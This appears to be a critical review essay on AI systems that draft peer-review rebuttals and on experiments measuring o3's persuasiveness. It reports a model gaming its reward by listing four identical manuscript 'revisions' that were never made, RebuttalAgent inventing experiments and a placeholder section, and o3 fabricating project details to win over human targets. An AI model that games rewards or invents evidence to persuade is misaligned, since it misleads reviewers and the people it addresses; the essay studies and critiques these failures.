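- The format term is all or nothing. A simple program checks whether the output contains an analysis, a strategy and a response, each correctly labelled.
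- The reasoning term rewards an analysis and strategy that match a reference version, which presumably comes from the stronger models.
- The response term rewards a reply that is persuasive, clear and well supported by evidence.
- The diversity term rewards a reply that does not resemble a set of stock replies.

The fine-tuned model from the previous stage supplies the last three scores, which is why He and colleagues call the method "self-reward". This means they don't have to train a separate judge, but the model may miss the same errors as a judge that it misses as a writer. If it misses the flaw in the softplus argument when writing, it will probably miss it when scoring too. No part of the reward depends on how a real reviewer reacted.

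He and colleagues added the diversity term because the model had learned to exploit the other terms. They give an example of what it wrote without the diversity term. A reviewer had asked whether an algorithm can handle "evidence variables", and whether adding them means starting again from the beginning. The model thanked the reviewer, wrote "we have taken the following actions", listed four numbered changes to the manuscript, and said at the end that these fully addressed the concern. Each change amounted to stating, in a different place, that the algorithm does not support evidence variables.

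The scoring instructions may explain why this worked. One criterion is constructiveness, defined as commitment to revisions and specific actions taken. Listing four revisions seems to show more commitment than listing one, even if all four are the same revision. The model can't edit the manuscript, so none of these actions had happened.

To stop this, the diversity judge gives low scores to replies that follow a thanks, list and summary pattern, split one action into several items, or use phrases such as "in the revised manuscript, we have taken the following actions". Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1. A templated reply with perfect format, 0.8 for reasoning, 0.9 for response and 0.1 for diversity scores 0.64 overall. A less formulaic reply with 0.8 for diversity and the same other scores gets 0.85, so training strongly favours dropping the template.

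With the diversity term, the model answered the question about evidence variables in ordinary paragraphs, which He and colleagues describe as richer and more human. However, this reply contradicts the templated one. According to the templated reply, the user must start again from the beginning, while according to the other, this isn't necessary. At least one must be wrong, but the judge is instructed to ignore technical correctness when applying the diversity term. The term also penalises one template without directly rewarding variety, so the model could settle into another. He and colleagues print two replies from the finished model as case studies, and both open by thanking the reviewer for an important question and end by thanking the reviewer again.

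### Planning from the evidence

Other systems base the reply on what the paper can support, not on the reviewer's state of mind. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)*, describe a system that splits the review into points and retrieves 15 paragraphs for each one, much as RebuttalAgent does, but plans the reply differently. A language model proposes up to five lines of defence without seeing the paper, and a small neural network then estimates how well the retrieved paragraphs support each one.

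Each proposal is either a clarification (the reviewer has misunderstood something) or a justification (the reviewer is right, but it doesn't undermine the paper). In one example, a reviewer objects that a method for hiding secret images performs much worse than a rival called HiNet. The proposals include arguing that the usual accuracy measure is unsuitable, that the method beats HiNet under certain conditions, and that it can handle a much harder task. The network scored a paragraph about challenging tasks as strong support for the last of these. An author can use these scores to see which paragraph supports which argument, which is harder to do with a profile and a strategy in free text.

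Han and colleagues trained the network on real rebuttals that preceded a higher score. For each point, it had to pick the human authors' argument from a set that also contained five machine-written alternatives. It chose correctly 98.6% of the time, where guessing would give 17%. It may have done so simply by recognising which argument came from someone who had read the paper, rather than by judging which would work, since the model that wrote the alternatives had not seen the paper. Even a version of the network that saw none of the paper's text was right 62% of the time, so the human arguments were fairly easy to spot from their content or wording alone. In use, all the proposals come from the model that hasn't read the paper, and the accuracy figure doesn't measure how well the network chooses among those.

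The training signal is also less reliable than it looks, because some reviews lacked an initial score and Han and colleagues had a language model guess it from the discussion and the final score. In the resulting data, 38% of scores rise, well above the share at ICLR in 2024 or 2025. The data cover many conferences and years, so the rates needn't match, but the gap suggests that some unchanged scores may have been counted as successes because the model guessed too low an initial score.

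DRPG never plans to concede a point or offer a new experiment. Han and colleagues' reasons are that language models tend to admit weaknesses too readily and that promising an experiment is an easy way to avoid answering. Both seem true, but some objections are correct, and DRPG must then argue either that the reviewer has misread the paper or that the flaw doesn't matter. One sample proposal in its instructions answers a complaint about a missing experiment by saying that the experiment is already in the paper. If the network fails to reject a proposal like that when it is false, the reply will misstate what is in the paper. As a safeguard, the system uses a proposal only when the network is at least 80% confident in it, which happens for about 62% of points. For the rest, the model writes a reply without a plan, but still under instructions to defend the paper.

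### When the paper has no answer

*Paper2Rebuttal* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) deals with missing experiments more directly. (Its system is also called RebuttalAgent but is unrelated to the one by He and colleagues.) For each concern, the *Paper2Rebuttal* system first checks whether the authors can answer from existing material. If they can, it drafts an argument and links it to passages in the paper. If the concern calls for a new experiment, it gives the authors a to-do item instead of a result. Any draft written before they have done the work has a visible placeholder for the result.

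The authors see the plan before the system writes the reply, and can correct the reasoning or remove work they have no time for. For the expert in He and colleagues' sample review, the plan would include an instruction to run the method with ResNet-101, and the reply would have a gap until someone did. If the authors can run the experiment before the deadline, this is more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the comparison is unnecessary.

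Paper2Rebuttal also differs in how it gathers evidence. It works from a summary of the whole paper and restores the original wording only for passages that bear on the concern. When the paper alone can't settle a concern, as often happens with novelty disputes, it searches the literature and summarises what it finds. The search seems to matter most. Ma and colleagues removed one component at a time and had a model judge score the results. Without the search, the score for covering the reviewer's points fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 5, the largest drop in coverage for any component. Paper2Rebuttal also checks for conflicts between replies, so that a concession to one reviewer doesn't contradict a defence to another. RebuttalAgent writes each reply separately and has no such check, although a paper's reviewers can often read one another's exchanges.

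The system prompts existing models, with no special training. In the main experiments, Ma and colleagues ran it from start to finish without any authors involved. They call the results a lower bound on what it can do in practice, which is plausible, but those experiments didn't test the most important safeguard, author involvement.

### Is the reviewer right?

None of these designs does much to check whether the criticism is justified, although a good reply depends on it. *Defend* (Khatri and Patwardhan, 2026) includes this check. The system first drafts a reply to each part of the review. If the author is unhappy with a draft, the system predicts whether the reviewer's statement is "deficient", meaning mistaken, vague or otherwise unreasonable. If so, it predicts the kind of error, such as misreading a claim or asking for something beyond the paper's scope. It then chooses an action, such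 as conceding or rejecting the criticism, and writes the reply. The author can correct the system at each step by choosing from a list, which takes less effort than writing a reply from scratch.

The system needs these corrections. Khatri and Patwardhan tested the automatic predictions on 185 segments from reviews of four papers, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model by then. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of cases a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The model scored 0.53 at telling deficient statements from reasonable ones, not much better than tossing a coin, and 0.16 at choosing the action. A newer model would probably do better, but the author often knows whether a reviewer has misread a proof, while the model has to predict it.

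Khatri and Patwardhan then compared replies based on the model's own predictions with replies based on the correct labels, as if an author had fixed every mistake. A model judge checked whether the replies refuted the reviewer where the real authors had done so. With the correct labels, this score rose from 0.29 to 0.76, and factual correctness rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Part of the gain is built into the test. Human annotators had confirmed the labels by looking at the authors' actual replies, so the model learned which move the authors had made before the judge compared its reply with theirs. But the result suggests that a model can write a decent refutation once someone has told it that one is called for.

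Six researchers who had written rebuttals before also tried the tool. On average, they gave it 4.25 out of 5 for saving effort and 3.8 for whether they would use it for real rebuttals. With so few people and no other tool for comparison, these ratings show only that the steps are usable.

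## Are such replies more persuasive, and is the reviewer profile the reason?

RebuttalAgent's replies get clearly higher ratings than those of Qwen3-8B, the model it is built on. Nobody has reported sending them to real reviewers, so we don't know whether they are more persuasive in practice. The evidence that the reviewer profile is responsible for the higher ratings is fairly weak, and some evidence suggests otherwise.

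### Four ways to measure persuasiveness

The cheapest method is to have a model judge rate the replies. It can rate thousands, but it has no settled opinion of the paper to revise, so it only estimates how persuasive a reply ought to be. Its ratings can also depend on features that have little to do with the argument. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a reviewer objected that a dataset contained only 20 images. Two machine-written replies said that this was enough for a proof of concept, but neither explained why. GPT-4o preferred the second because it referred to specific tables in the paper, although the first had referred to two of the same three.

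Human onlookers who didn't write the review can rate replies too, but they judge how persuasive a reply looks to someone outside the dispute, and they often can't check its claims. He and colleagues present one RebuttalAgent reply, about how a paper defines its "canonical space", as an example of good work. According to the reply, one sampling method led to "slightly faster convergence" in additional experiments, and the details now appear in "Section X.Y". RebuttalAgent can't run experiments, and "X.Y" is a placeholder it never filled in. An onlooker might notice the placeholder but couldn't tell whether anyone had run the experiments.

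A more direct method is to record what the target believes or chooses, show them the argument, and record it again. If the experimenters also assign arguments at random, they can attribute the difference to the argument. Moore and colleagues' game MindGames measures persuasion by the target's choice. This method doesn't measure whether the target was right to change their mind, and in an experiment the target usually has little at stake.

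The last measure is the reviewer's change of score, which *How Effective is Your Rebuttal?* tries to explain. Real decisions depend on these scores, but many things besides the rebuttal affect them, and a reviewer may concede a point without changing the score. Arbuzov and colleagues add that we can't determine from public scores how often a rebuttal corrected a mistaken review. Old score changes also pose a problem for anyone testing a new system, because they record reactions only to the replies that were sent, not to those the system would write.

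He and colleagues used model judges and human onlookers. Their results are therefore about how good the replies look.

### The judge behind the main result

The main judge, Rebuttal-RM, is a version of Qwen3-8B that He and colleagues trained to score replies. It reads the review, the comment, a candidate reply and only the retrieved paragraphs of the paper. It then gives the reply marks out of 10 for attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness, with a short explanation.

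The training data contain more than 102,000 replies, some by real authors, some that GPT-4.1 had polished to represent a high standard, and some by a range of other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the machine-written replies. For the authors' own replies, He and colleagues treated those that preceded a higher reviewer score as high quality and marked them by hand. Real reviewers influenced the judge only through this selection. (The main text gives the number of authors' replies as 12,000 and an appendix table gives 48,000, so Gemini supplied somewhere between just over half and nearly nine tenths of the labels.)

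Rebuttal-RM's agreement with human ratings averages 0.812, compared with 0.745 for GPT-4.1 and 0.664 for Qwen3-8B without the extra training. This average combines two correlation coefficients with the share of marks that fell in the right range. The advantage over GPT-4.1 is largest for attitude (0.86 against 0.75) and smaller for persuasiveness (0.81 against 0.76). All the accuracy figures are whole percentages, which would be consistent with a test on about 100 replies. If the sample was that small, the difference for persuasiveness could well be due to chance.

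Rebuttal-RM also has much in common with the system it judges. Both started from Qwen3-8B. The judge learned from replies that GPT-4.1 had polished, and RebuttalAgent learned to write from replies that GPT-4.1 and other models had rewritten. RebuttalAgent's reinforcement learning also seems to have used the same scoring instructions as the judge, since He and colleagues list them among the reward prompts. So a high score from Rebuttal-RM partly shows that training taught RebuttalAgent to meet a particular set of criteria.

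### From 7.96 to 9.42

For a test on 6,000 reviewer comments, He and colleagues report scores of 7.96 out of 10 for Qwen3-8B and 9.42 for RebuttalAgent, a gain of 18.3%. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger general model, scored 9.21, and GPT-4.1 scored 8.50. On another 2,000 comments from more recent reviews, RebuttalAgent again scored higher than o3, 9.34 to 9.09.

Averaged over the four types of comment, RebuttalAgent scored 8.90 for persuasiveness, well above Qwen3-8B's 7.31 but almost the same as o3's 8.83. It was also about level with o3 on constructiveness. Its lead over o3 came mostly from attitude, meaning tone and professionalism (9.98 against 9.21), and partly from clarity (9.23 against 8.94). Courtesy presumably helps with real reviewers, but a more courteous reply doesn't necessarily make a better argument.

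In the human test, three researchers with reviewing experience rated replies to 100 comments without knowing which system had written them. Their ratings agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). RebuttalAgent averaged 9.57 and o3 9.26. Here RebuttalAgent did lead on persuasiveness, by 9.34 to 9.04, although the largest gap was again in attitude. The raters gave 9 or more to nearly everything from the strong models, which makes it hard to tell good replies from very good ones.

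He and colleagues don't report how the real authors' replies scored, so we can't tell whether RebuttalAgent writes better rebuttals than the researchers it is meant to help. The closest comparison is RebuttalFT, a version of Qwen3-8B that they trained to imitate human rebuttals. It scored 6.35 with Rebuttal-RM and 6.75 with the human raters, well below Qwen3-8B without that training. Typical human rebuttals may be poor, or a small model may imitate them badly, which seems likely when the originals report experiments the model has no information about.

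### A different judge, a different winner

He and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as judges.

| System | Rebuttal-RM | GPT-4.1 as judge | GPT-5 as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RebuttalFT | 6.35 | 5.80 | 4.22 | 6.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.96 | 7.90 | 6.02 | 8.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.64 | 8.70 | 7.46 | 9.08 |
| o3 | 9.21 | 9.10 | 8.64 | 9.26 |
| RebuttalAgent | 9.42 | 9.27 | 7.83 | 9.57 |

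All the judges rated RebuttalAgent far above Qwen3-8B, so that result is solid as far as ratings go. The comparison with o3 varies much more between judges. GPT-5 scored o3 at 8.64 and RebuttalAgent at 7.83, a bigger gap than any in RebuttalAgent's favour. On persuasiveness alone, GPT-5 gave o3 an average of 8.0 and RebuttalAgent 6.5, about the same as DeepSeek-R1. RebuttalAgent stayed ahead of DeepSeek-R1 overall mainly because it scored higher on constructiveness, the criterion that rewards commitment to revisions.

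It isn't clear which judge to trust. GPT-5 and o3 both come from OpenAI, and a judge may favour text that resembles its own. But GPT-4.1 wrote some of the replies that RebuttalAgent learned from, so it might favour RebuttalAgent for the same reason. The human raters agree with GPT-4.1, though on a small sample. The choice of judge also matters outside rebuttals. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) had several language models review original and reworded versions of the same papers, and found that the effect of the rewording depended on the reviewing model.

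The best evidence against relying on Rebuttal-RM comes from He and colleagues' own tests. They trained one variant of RebuttalAgent with rewards from Rebuttal-RM and another with rewards from GPT-4.1. Rebuttal-RM gave 9.45 to the variant trained on its own rewards, 9.42 to the standard RebuttalAgent and 9.35 to the GPT-4.1 variant. Human raters reversed that order, giving the three 8.96, 9.57 and 9.59 respectively. They also rated the variant that Rebuttal-RM scored highest below o3, DeepSeek-R1 and even GPT-4.1.

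This is what one would expect if the variant had learned what Rebuttal-RM scores highly, including things that people don't like. It also means that the judge, however well it agrees with people overall, doesn't reliably match them on fine distinctions among strong systems, which make up most of the evidence about the profile.

### Taking the profile away

The best evidence that the profile helps comes from a test in which He and colleagues removed one part of RebuttalAgent at a time and scored each version with Rebuttal-RM. The score fell from 9.42 to 9.04 without the profile, and to 9.31 without the strategy. The mark for persuasiveness fell from 8.90 to 8.31 without the profile, and hardly changed without the strategy.

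Even so, the version with no profile scored 1.08 points above Qwen3-8B, which is about three quarters of RebuttalAgent's whole gain. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something else, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. The model scored 8.27 after learning only from example profiles, strategies and replies, and reinforcement learning added another 1.15 points. When He and colleagues removed the part of the reward for reply quality, the score fell to 8.63, a larger drop than for any other part they removed.

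Two more results don't fit well with the idea that good profiles make the replies persuasive. One version, labelled "w/o Thinking", scored 9.37 overall and 8.92 for persuasiveness, almost the same as the full system. He and colleagues don't define the label, but elsewhere they use "think" for the profile and the strategy together. If it means the same here, removing both parts did less harm than removing either one. When they instead dropped the reward for accurate analysis and sound strategy, the overall score fell to 9.23, but persuasiveness rose to 9.17.

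Each figure seems to come from a single training run, and two runs of the same recipe can produce somewhat different models, so a drop of 0.11 may be due to chance. The drop of 0.38 without the profile is more likely to be real, but Rebuttal-RM made a larger error than that when it scored the variant trained on its own rewards.

### Giving the profile to another model

He and colleagues also had two ordinary models write replies using the profiles and strategies that RebuttalAgent had written. This is in some ways a better test, because it involves no retraining.

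| What the model received | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, leaving out comments on presentation | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 7.31 | 7.34 | 6.96 |
| The profile | 7.70 | 7.45 | 7.10 |
| The strategy | 7.88 | 7.65 | 7.80 |
| Both | 7.90 | 7.66 | 7.76 |

The strategy helped much more than the profile, especially for Llama, where the strategy added 0.84 points and the profile added 0.14. Adding the profile to a model that already had the strategy made almost no difference.

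The middle column is there because the published figures for Qwen3-8B probably contain a mistake. In the row for the model with nothing extra, two of the scores for comments on presentation are identical to those for comments on significance (7.59 and 6.64). In the main results, the same model's presentation scores are 8.51 and 8.08. If somebody copied the wrong cells, the starting score is too low and all the gains in the first column are too large. Without the presentation comments, the profile adds about 0.11 points to Qwen3-8B's average for clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness, much like its effect on Llama. He and colleagues also single out a 21% gain on presentation comments, which would be about 9% with the scores from the main results.

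The profile may still be useful. RebuttalAgent writes the strategy after the profile, so the strategy may already contain the useful information from the profile. In that case, showing the profile to the receiving model as well would add nothing. Testing this would require comparing these strategies with ones that RebuttalAgent wrote without a profile or with another reviewer's profile. He and colleagues report neither comparison.

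The strategies may also have helped for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's mind. A more highly trained model wrote them, so the ordinary models may have benefited from its choice of arguments.

Prompting experiments by He and colleagues with stronger models are no more encouraging. When GPT-4.1 analysed the reviewer's comments and wrote a plan before replying, its score fell slightly, from 8.50 to 8.37. With the full sequence of profile, strategy and response, its score rose to 8.76. But the average marks for clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness all stayed within about 0.01 of their values without the sequence, so the gain apparently came from the mark for attitude. For o3, the full sequence raised the overall score from 9.21 to 9.34 and persuasiveness by about 0.15. A simpler method with no reviewer profile, in which GPT-4.1 drafted a reply and then criticised and revised it, scored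 8.72.

### Could these tests detect theory of mind?

Nobody compared the profiles with what reviewers believed, so the tests can't show whether the profiles were accurate or only plausible. Filling in the form makes the model reread the review before answering, which could improve the reply even if the profile were wrong.

A deeper problem is that these tests can reward a reply only for fitting the text of the review, not for being right about the person who wrote it. Suppose a reviewer calls a paper incremental because of an older paper that the review doesn't name. A system that modelled the reviewer well might identify the older paper and explain the difference, which could change the reviewer's mind. Rebuttal-RM has only the review to go on, so it would have no basis for giving the reply extra credit, and it might even mark it down for discussing a paper that nobody had mentioned. The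 human raters were in much the same position.

### Systems that plan from evidence

Systems with no reviewer profile also improve on ordinary prompting. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of replies and turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If one system's score is $d$ points higher than another's, it should win a proportion

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of their comparisons. With Qwen3-8B writing the replies, DRPG scored 1054, and the same system without its planner scored 1004. A 50-point gap corresponds to winning 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With GPT-oss-20B, the gap was only 13 points, or 52%.

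Han and colleagues also tested a planner that uses Purkayastha and colleagues' jiu-jitsu templates. It did about as well as no planner, winning 54% of comparisons using Qwen3-8B, 44% using GPT-oss-20B and around half using the other two models. DRPG beat the template planner with all four models. In this comparison, finding an argument that the paper supports helped more than matching a stock reply to the type of complaint. The comparison doesn't test reviewer profiles, because the templates contain very little information about the individual reviewer.

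A plan can also make a reply worse. When Han and colleagues restricted DRPG to justifications, so that it always argued that the objection didn't undermine the paper, its replies won only 35% of comparisons against the version without a planner.

GPT-4o also judged DRPG's replies better than the real authors' in 51% to 76% of comparisons, depending on the model. But GPT-4o was instructed to assume that authors could not revise the paper, and to disregard promises and suggestions of revision. Human authors often promise revisions and DRPG is designed not to, so the comparison favoured DRPG. Rebuttal-RM has the opposite bias because it rewards commitments to revise. Each system would probably score lower with the other's judge.

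Han and colleagues' second measure comes closer to real reviewers. They trained a small model to predict the score a reviewer gave after reading the rebuttal, and it predicted the exact score 71% of the time. That is only about seven percentage points better than always predicting no change, which would be right 64% of the time because 1,347 of the 2,097 scores in the evaluation data never changed.

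By this measure, the differences between the replies nearly disappear. The real authors' replies led to an average predicted score of 5.72 out of 10. DRPG's replies with Qwen3-8B led to 5.78, or 5.75 without the planner. If scores rise one point at a time, the planner's gain of 0.03 means one extra rise in about every 33 reviews. The planner's effect was largest with GPT-oss-20B, at 0.13 points, and was zero with Llama 3.3. The predictor isn't accurate enough to settle the matter, but it is the only judge here trained on reviewers' scores on a large scale.

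Han and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of three computer scientists on 50 reviews, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority 78% of the time. They had chosen the examples so that GPT-4o preferred the versions with and without the planner equally often. That is a sensible way to test GPT-4o as a judge, but it can't show which version people prefer overall.

### What the authors themselves noticed

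Ma and colleagues tested Paper2Rebuttal on 106 exchanges about 20 ICLR 2023 papers, with Gemini-3-Flash scoring the replies out of 5. For each of four models, they compared the full system with simply asking the same model for a rebuttal. The full system raised the average score by 0.38 to 0.57 points. When Gemini-3-Flash also wrote the replies, the average rose from 3.85 to 4.23, and using GPT-5-mini as a second judge gave a similar result for those replies (3.84 to 4.13). The largest gains were in how specifically the replies answered the reviewer, while those for evidence were mostly small.

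When Ma and colleagues switched off the search for outside literature, the score for specificity fell from 4.49 to 4.19 and the score for constructiveness from 4.09 to 3.82. When they removed the automatic checks on the plan, coverage of the reviewer's points rose very slightly, from 4.51 to 4.54. They attribute the rise to the model judge, which gave credit for long, vague replies that touched on everything. The difference is so small that it may be noise, but their explanation is a useful warning about model judges, which their own evaluation relies on.

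Their human test is the most informative of the three, because the raters knew the papers. After the rebuttal period for CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, nine researchers rated replies to 33 reviewer comments on their own submissions, without knowing which system had written each reply. For faithfulness and argument, they gave 2.88 out of 5 to Gemini-3-Flash alone and 4.33 to Paper2Rebuttal with the same model, a gap of 1.45 points. The model judge's marks for argument on the same replies were 3.56 and 3.77, a gap of 0.21.

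The two scales and criteria aren't identical, but a likely reason is that authors can recognise an invented result or an impossible promise about their own work. They are probably the best available raters of whether a rebuttal is valid, but they are less suited to rating whether it persuades because they already agree with its conclusion.

Khatri and Patwardhan's system, Defend, is a useful comparison for the reviewer profile because it also makes guesses about the review before replying. With its own guesses, the model scored 0.29 for refuting the reviewer where the real authors had. It scored the same when it replied to each part of the review separately without guessing first, and 0.12 when it wrote the whole rebuttal at once. The extra step therefore improved refutation only when someone supplied the correct labels. If reviewer profiles work the same way, their value depends on their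 accuracy, which nobody has measured.

### Real reviewers

No published trial appears to have tested whether machine-written rebuttals sway real reviewers more than human-written ones, or whether using a reviewer profile makes rebuttals more persuasive. The nearest experiments concern other kinds of text. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes a randomised trial of simulated peer review in which reviewers' decisions did not differ significantly between papers with human-written abstracts and papers with AI-written ones. An abstract doesn't have to overcome an objection, so this result is weak evidence about rebuttals.

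Large trials of AI assistance in and around peer review are possible. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system suggested improvements to reviewers' reports, and another in which AI feedback on 31,020 preprints made authors 12.55% more likely to revise them within a month. Both tested feedback on existing text, so neither measured whether a machine-written reply could change the mind of someone who had objected.

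## Do persuasive models work out what the other side knows and wants?

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, persuaded people at least as often as human persuaders did, while asking them very little about what they knew or wanted. It nearly always failed when it could persuade a target only by finding those things out. Moore and colleagues, who published both results in 2026, conclude that a model can persuade without planning theory of mind, the ability to change someone's mind by using a causal understanding of it. The evidence for this is fairly good, but it is less clear whether o3 was unable to model its targets or just didn't ask. Some newer models do better on related tasks.

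### A game in which telling everything loses

In MindGames, a persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five, and its preferences may differ from the persuader's.

Moore and colleagues give an example about AI policy. The four facts that the target doesn't know come from their example, and the other five in this table are made up to fit the rules. The target likes all three attributes, so a proposal gains a point for each one it raises and loses a point for each one it lowers.

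| Proposal | Safety and control | Development speed | Public trust | Score from what the target knows | Score after the two winning disclosures | Score with all nine facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | Raises (unknown to target) | No effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | No effect | Raises (unknown to target) | Raises (unknown to target) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Lowers (unknown to target) | No effect | Raises | 1 | 0 | 0 |

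The persuader wants the target to choose A, but the target starts out preferring C. To win, the persuader has to reveal that A raises development speed and that C lowers safety. Either fact alone only produces a tie, and the standard target settles ties by keeping its earlier choice, so praising A without mentioning C fails. Telling the target everything also fails, because the two facts about B make B the best option.

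The right facts to disclose depend on what the target knows and likes. If this target disliked development speed, the first of the two winning facts would count against A. In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader can see the target's knowledge and preferences on screen. There are then only 16 combinations of missing facts to disclose, and a patient persuader can work out the result of each. In the "hidden" version, the persuader has to ask the target for this information.

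A persuader could also win by luck. Suppose it discloses $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating itself. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two spoil the result, and five make no difference. The probability of winning is

$$P=\frac{7^n-2\cdot 6^n+5^n}{9^n}$$

Of the $9^n$ possible sequences of disclosures, $7^n$ avoid both spoiling facts. From these, the formula subtracts the sequences that miss one necessary fact or the other ($6^n$ for each), then adds back the $5^n$ that miss both, since they were subtracted twice. With two random disclosures, the persuader wins 2.5% of the time. The probability peaks at 7.5% with six and falls to about 3.4% with twelve, because each extra disclosure is another chance to reveal a spoiling fact. The formula is slightly too strict, since it counts either spoiling fact as a loss, and in the example one fact about B would only bring B level with A. Moore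 and colleagues used 10% as the chance benchmark in their first experiment and 7.5% in the other two. They note that a simple rule of thumb might also beat random disclosure, so a score above the benchmark isn't proof of theory of mind.

### Against a bot that ignores rhetoric

In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. It treats every fact it receives as true and chooses the proposal with the highest score. It discloses its information and preferences truthfully, but only if the persuader asks. Rhetoric has no effect on it.

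o3 played about 200 games in each version. For comparison, Moore and colleagues reused human results from an earlier study, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, in which 124 people played 202 hidden and 199 revealed games. Each game allowed eight messages of up to 300 characters.

When the bot's mind was hidden, o3 won 6% of games and people won 29%. When it was revealed, o3 won 65% and people won 22%. Both differences are highly significant and survive a Holm correction, which guards against false positives from testing several hypotheses. o3's 6% was not significantly different from the 10% benchmark. The 2025 study found the same pattern in o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, which won 78% of revealed games but had a win rate 11 percentage points below people's in hidden ones.

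It is odd that people did no better with the answers on the screen, since they could have ignored them. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble understanding the instructions. Some won every game and others won none, so the average of 29% probably understates how well someone who understands the game can do.

In one of its published failures, o3 opened by telling the bot that proposal A would speed up the development of language models and raise public trust, and it pressed the same points in its next two messages. It didn't ask whether the bot valued these things until its fourth message. The bot disliked both, so o3's first three messages had given it reasons to reject A. o3 then claimed that A's effect on safety was a "10-point swing", although effects in the game have no sizes, and the bot ignored the claim.

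In a game about schools, one successful human persuader first asked the bot which proposal it preferred and what it liked and disliked. The bot disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness, which hardly any real person would. The persuader then pointed out that the bot's preferred proposal would raise competitiveness and the rival would lower it, and the bot switched to the rival.

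### Against people

The other two experiments used human targets, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or to o3. In one, with 152 participants, targets were assigned values like the bot's and earned a dollar for each game in which they chose the best proposal under those values. Persuaders earned a dollar for each win. In the other, with 79 participants, targets used their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey, and persuaders could also try to change what a target cared about.

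| Target | Target's mind | o3 won | Human persuaders won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% of 43 games | 34% of 44 games |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% of 35 games | 35% of 62 games |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% of 23 games | 37% of 57 games |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% of 18 games | 54% of 48 games |

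These samples are small because Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of the games. They kept 184 of 413 games with assigned values and 146 of 422 games with people's own values. Some of the excluded games were unfinished, but in most of them the target's choice before any message arrived didn't fit the target's values. Excluding these is reasonable, because a game can't test whether the persuader understood the target's values if the target isn't following them. But it removed three quarters of o3's completed games against people with their own values, and the 94% figure comes from 17 wins in 18 games.

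With assigned values, o3's lead in the revealed version is significant and holds up under every check Moore and colleagues ran. Its lead in the hidden version is not significant. With people's own values, the revealed lead has a p-value of 0.013, which the Holm correction raises to 0.051, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. When they put the excluded games back, this lead became clearly significant, and so did the lead in the hidden version.

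The difference between o3's own scores of 43% and 94% is less certain. It is significant after the Holm correction, but not when the excluded games are restored. So there is good evidence that o3 persuades people at least as well as paid strangers do, but only weak evidence that being shown a person's values and knowledge makes it more persuasive.

### Many facts, few questions

Moore and colleagues also counted how many facts each persuader disclosed and how many questions it asked about the target's knowledge or values. The figures are averages per game in the hidden version.

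| Target | o3: facts | o3: questions | People: facts | People: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 5.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| People with assigned values | 4.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| People with their own values | 5.1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

With human targets, o3 almost stopped asking questions but still won about half its games. Against people with assigned values, it asked more questions when it could already see the answers (2.2 per game) than when it couldn't (0.4).

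This is partly because people volunteer information. A target might open by asking which option is best for the environment, which tells the persuader what they want. But if o3 had used such hints to choose the right facts, those facts would have changed the bot's choice as well. Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden version with assigned values, the bot would have switched to the persuader's proposal in 2% of o3's games, while the human target switched in 51%.

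Some of that gap arises because the bot keeps its earlier choice when two proposals tie, while a person may go along with the persuader. Sometimes the persuader's proposal was also better for the target than the target's first choice, as A is better than C in the table above. People almost never ended up with a worse option than the bot would have picked, so o3 wasn't winning mainly by confusing them.

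Human persuaders did no better on this test. The bot would have switched in only 2% of their games, although they actually succeeded in 34%. Their results against the bot show that people can plan around what a listener knows and wants when they have to, but with a cooperative listener they mostly don't. This supports Moore and colleagues' main conclusion, which applies to people as well as machines.

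It is less clear what o3 did instead. Moore and colleagues suggest that it presented a large number of facts, or that it reused familiar arguments on each topic. Their figures don't support the first explanation very well. The number of different facts a persuader disclosed did not predict success in either experiment with people. When values were assigned, longer messages were associated with less success, although o3's messages were nearly three times as long as people's. Familiar arguments seem a more plausible explanation, especially with targets who have their own values. Most people want healthy oceans and good schools, so a persuader who assumes this will usually be right without asking.

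The transcripts suggest another possibility, that o3 made things up. In one game, a target asked how a proposal for ocean energy would help marine ecosystems. The game specifies only whether a proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect their health. o3 replied that the project would use light moorings that leave the seabed undisturbed and frames that serve as artificial reefs, and would spend 2% of revenue on restoring kelp and coral. It later put the yearly risk to fish and birds below 0.01% of local stocks, and the target chose o3's proposal.

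The table counts only statements about the proposals' listed effects, so it misses details like these, and we don't know how much of o3's success depended on them. The bot would have ignored them, but a reviewer might not ignore similar details, such as RebuttalAgent's invented "slightly faster convergence."

### Was o3 unable to model a mind, or did it just not ask?

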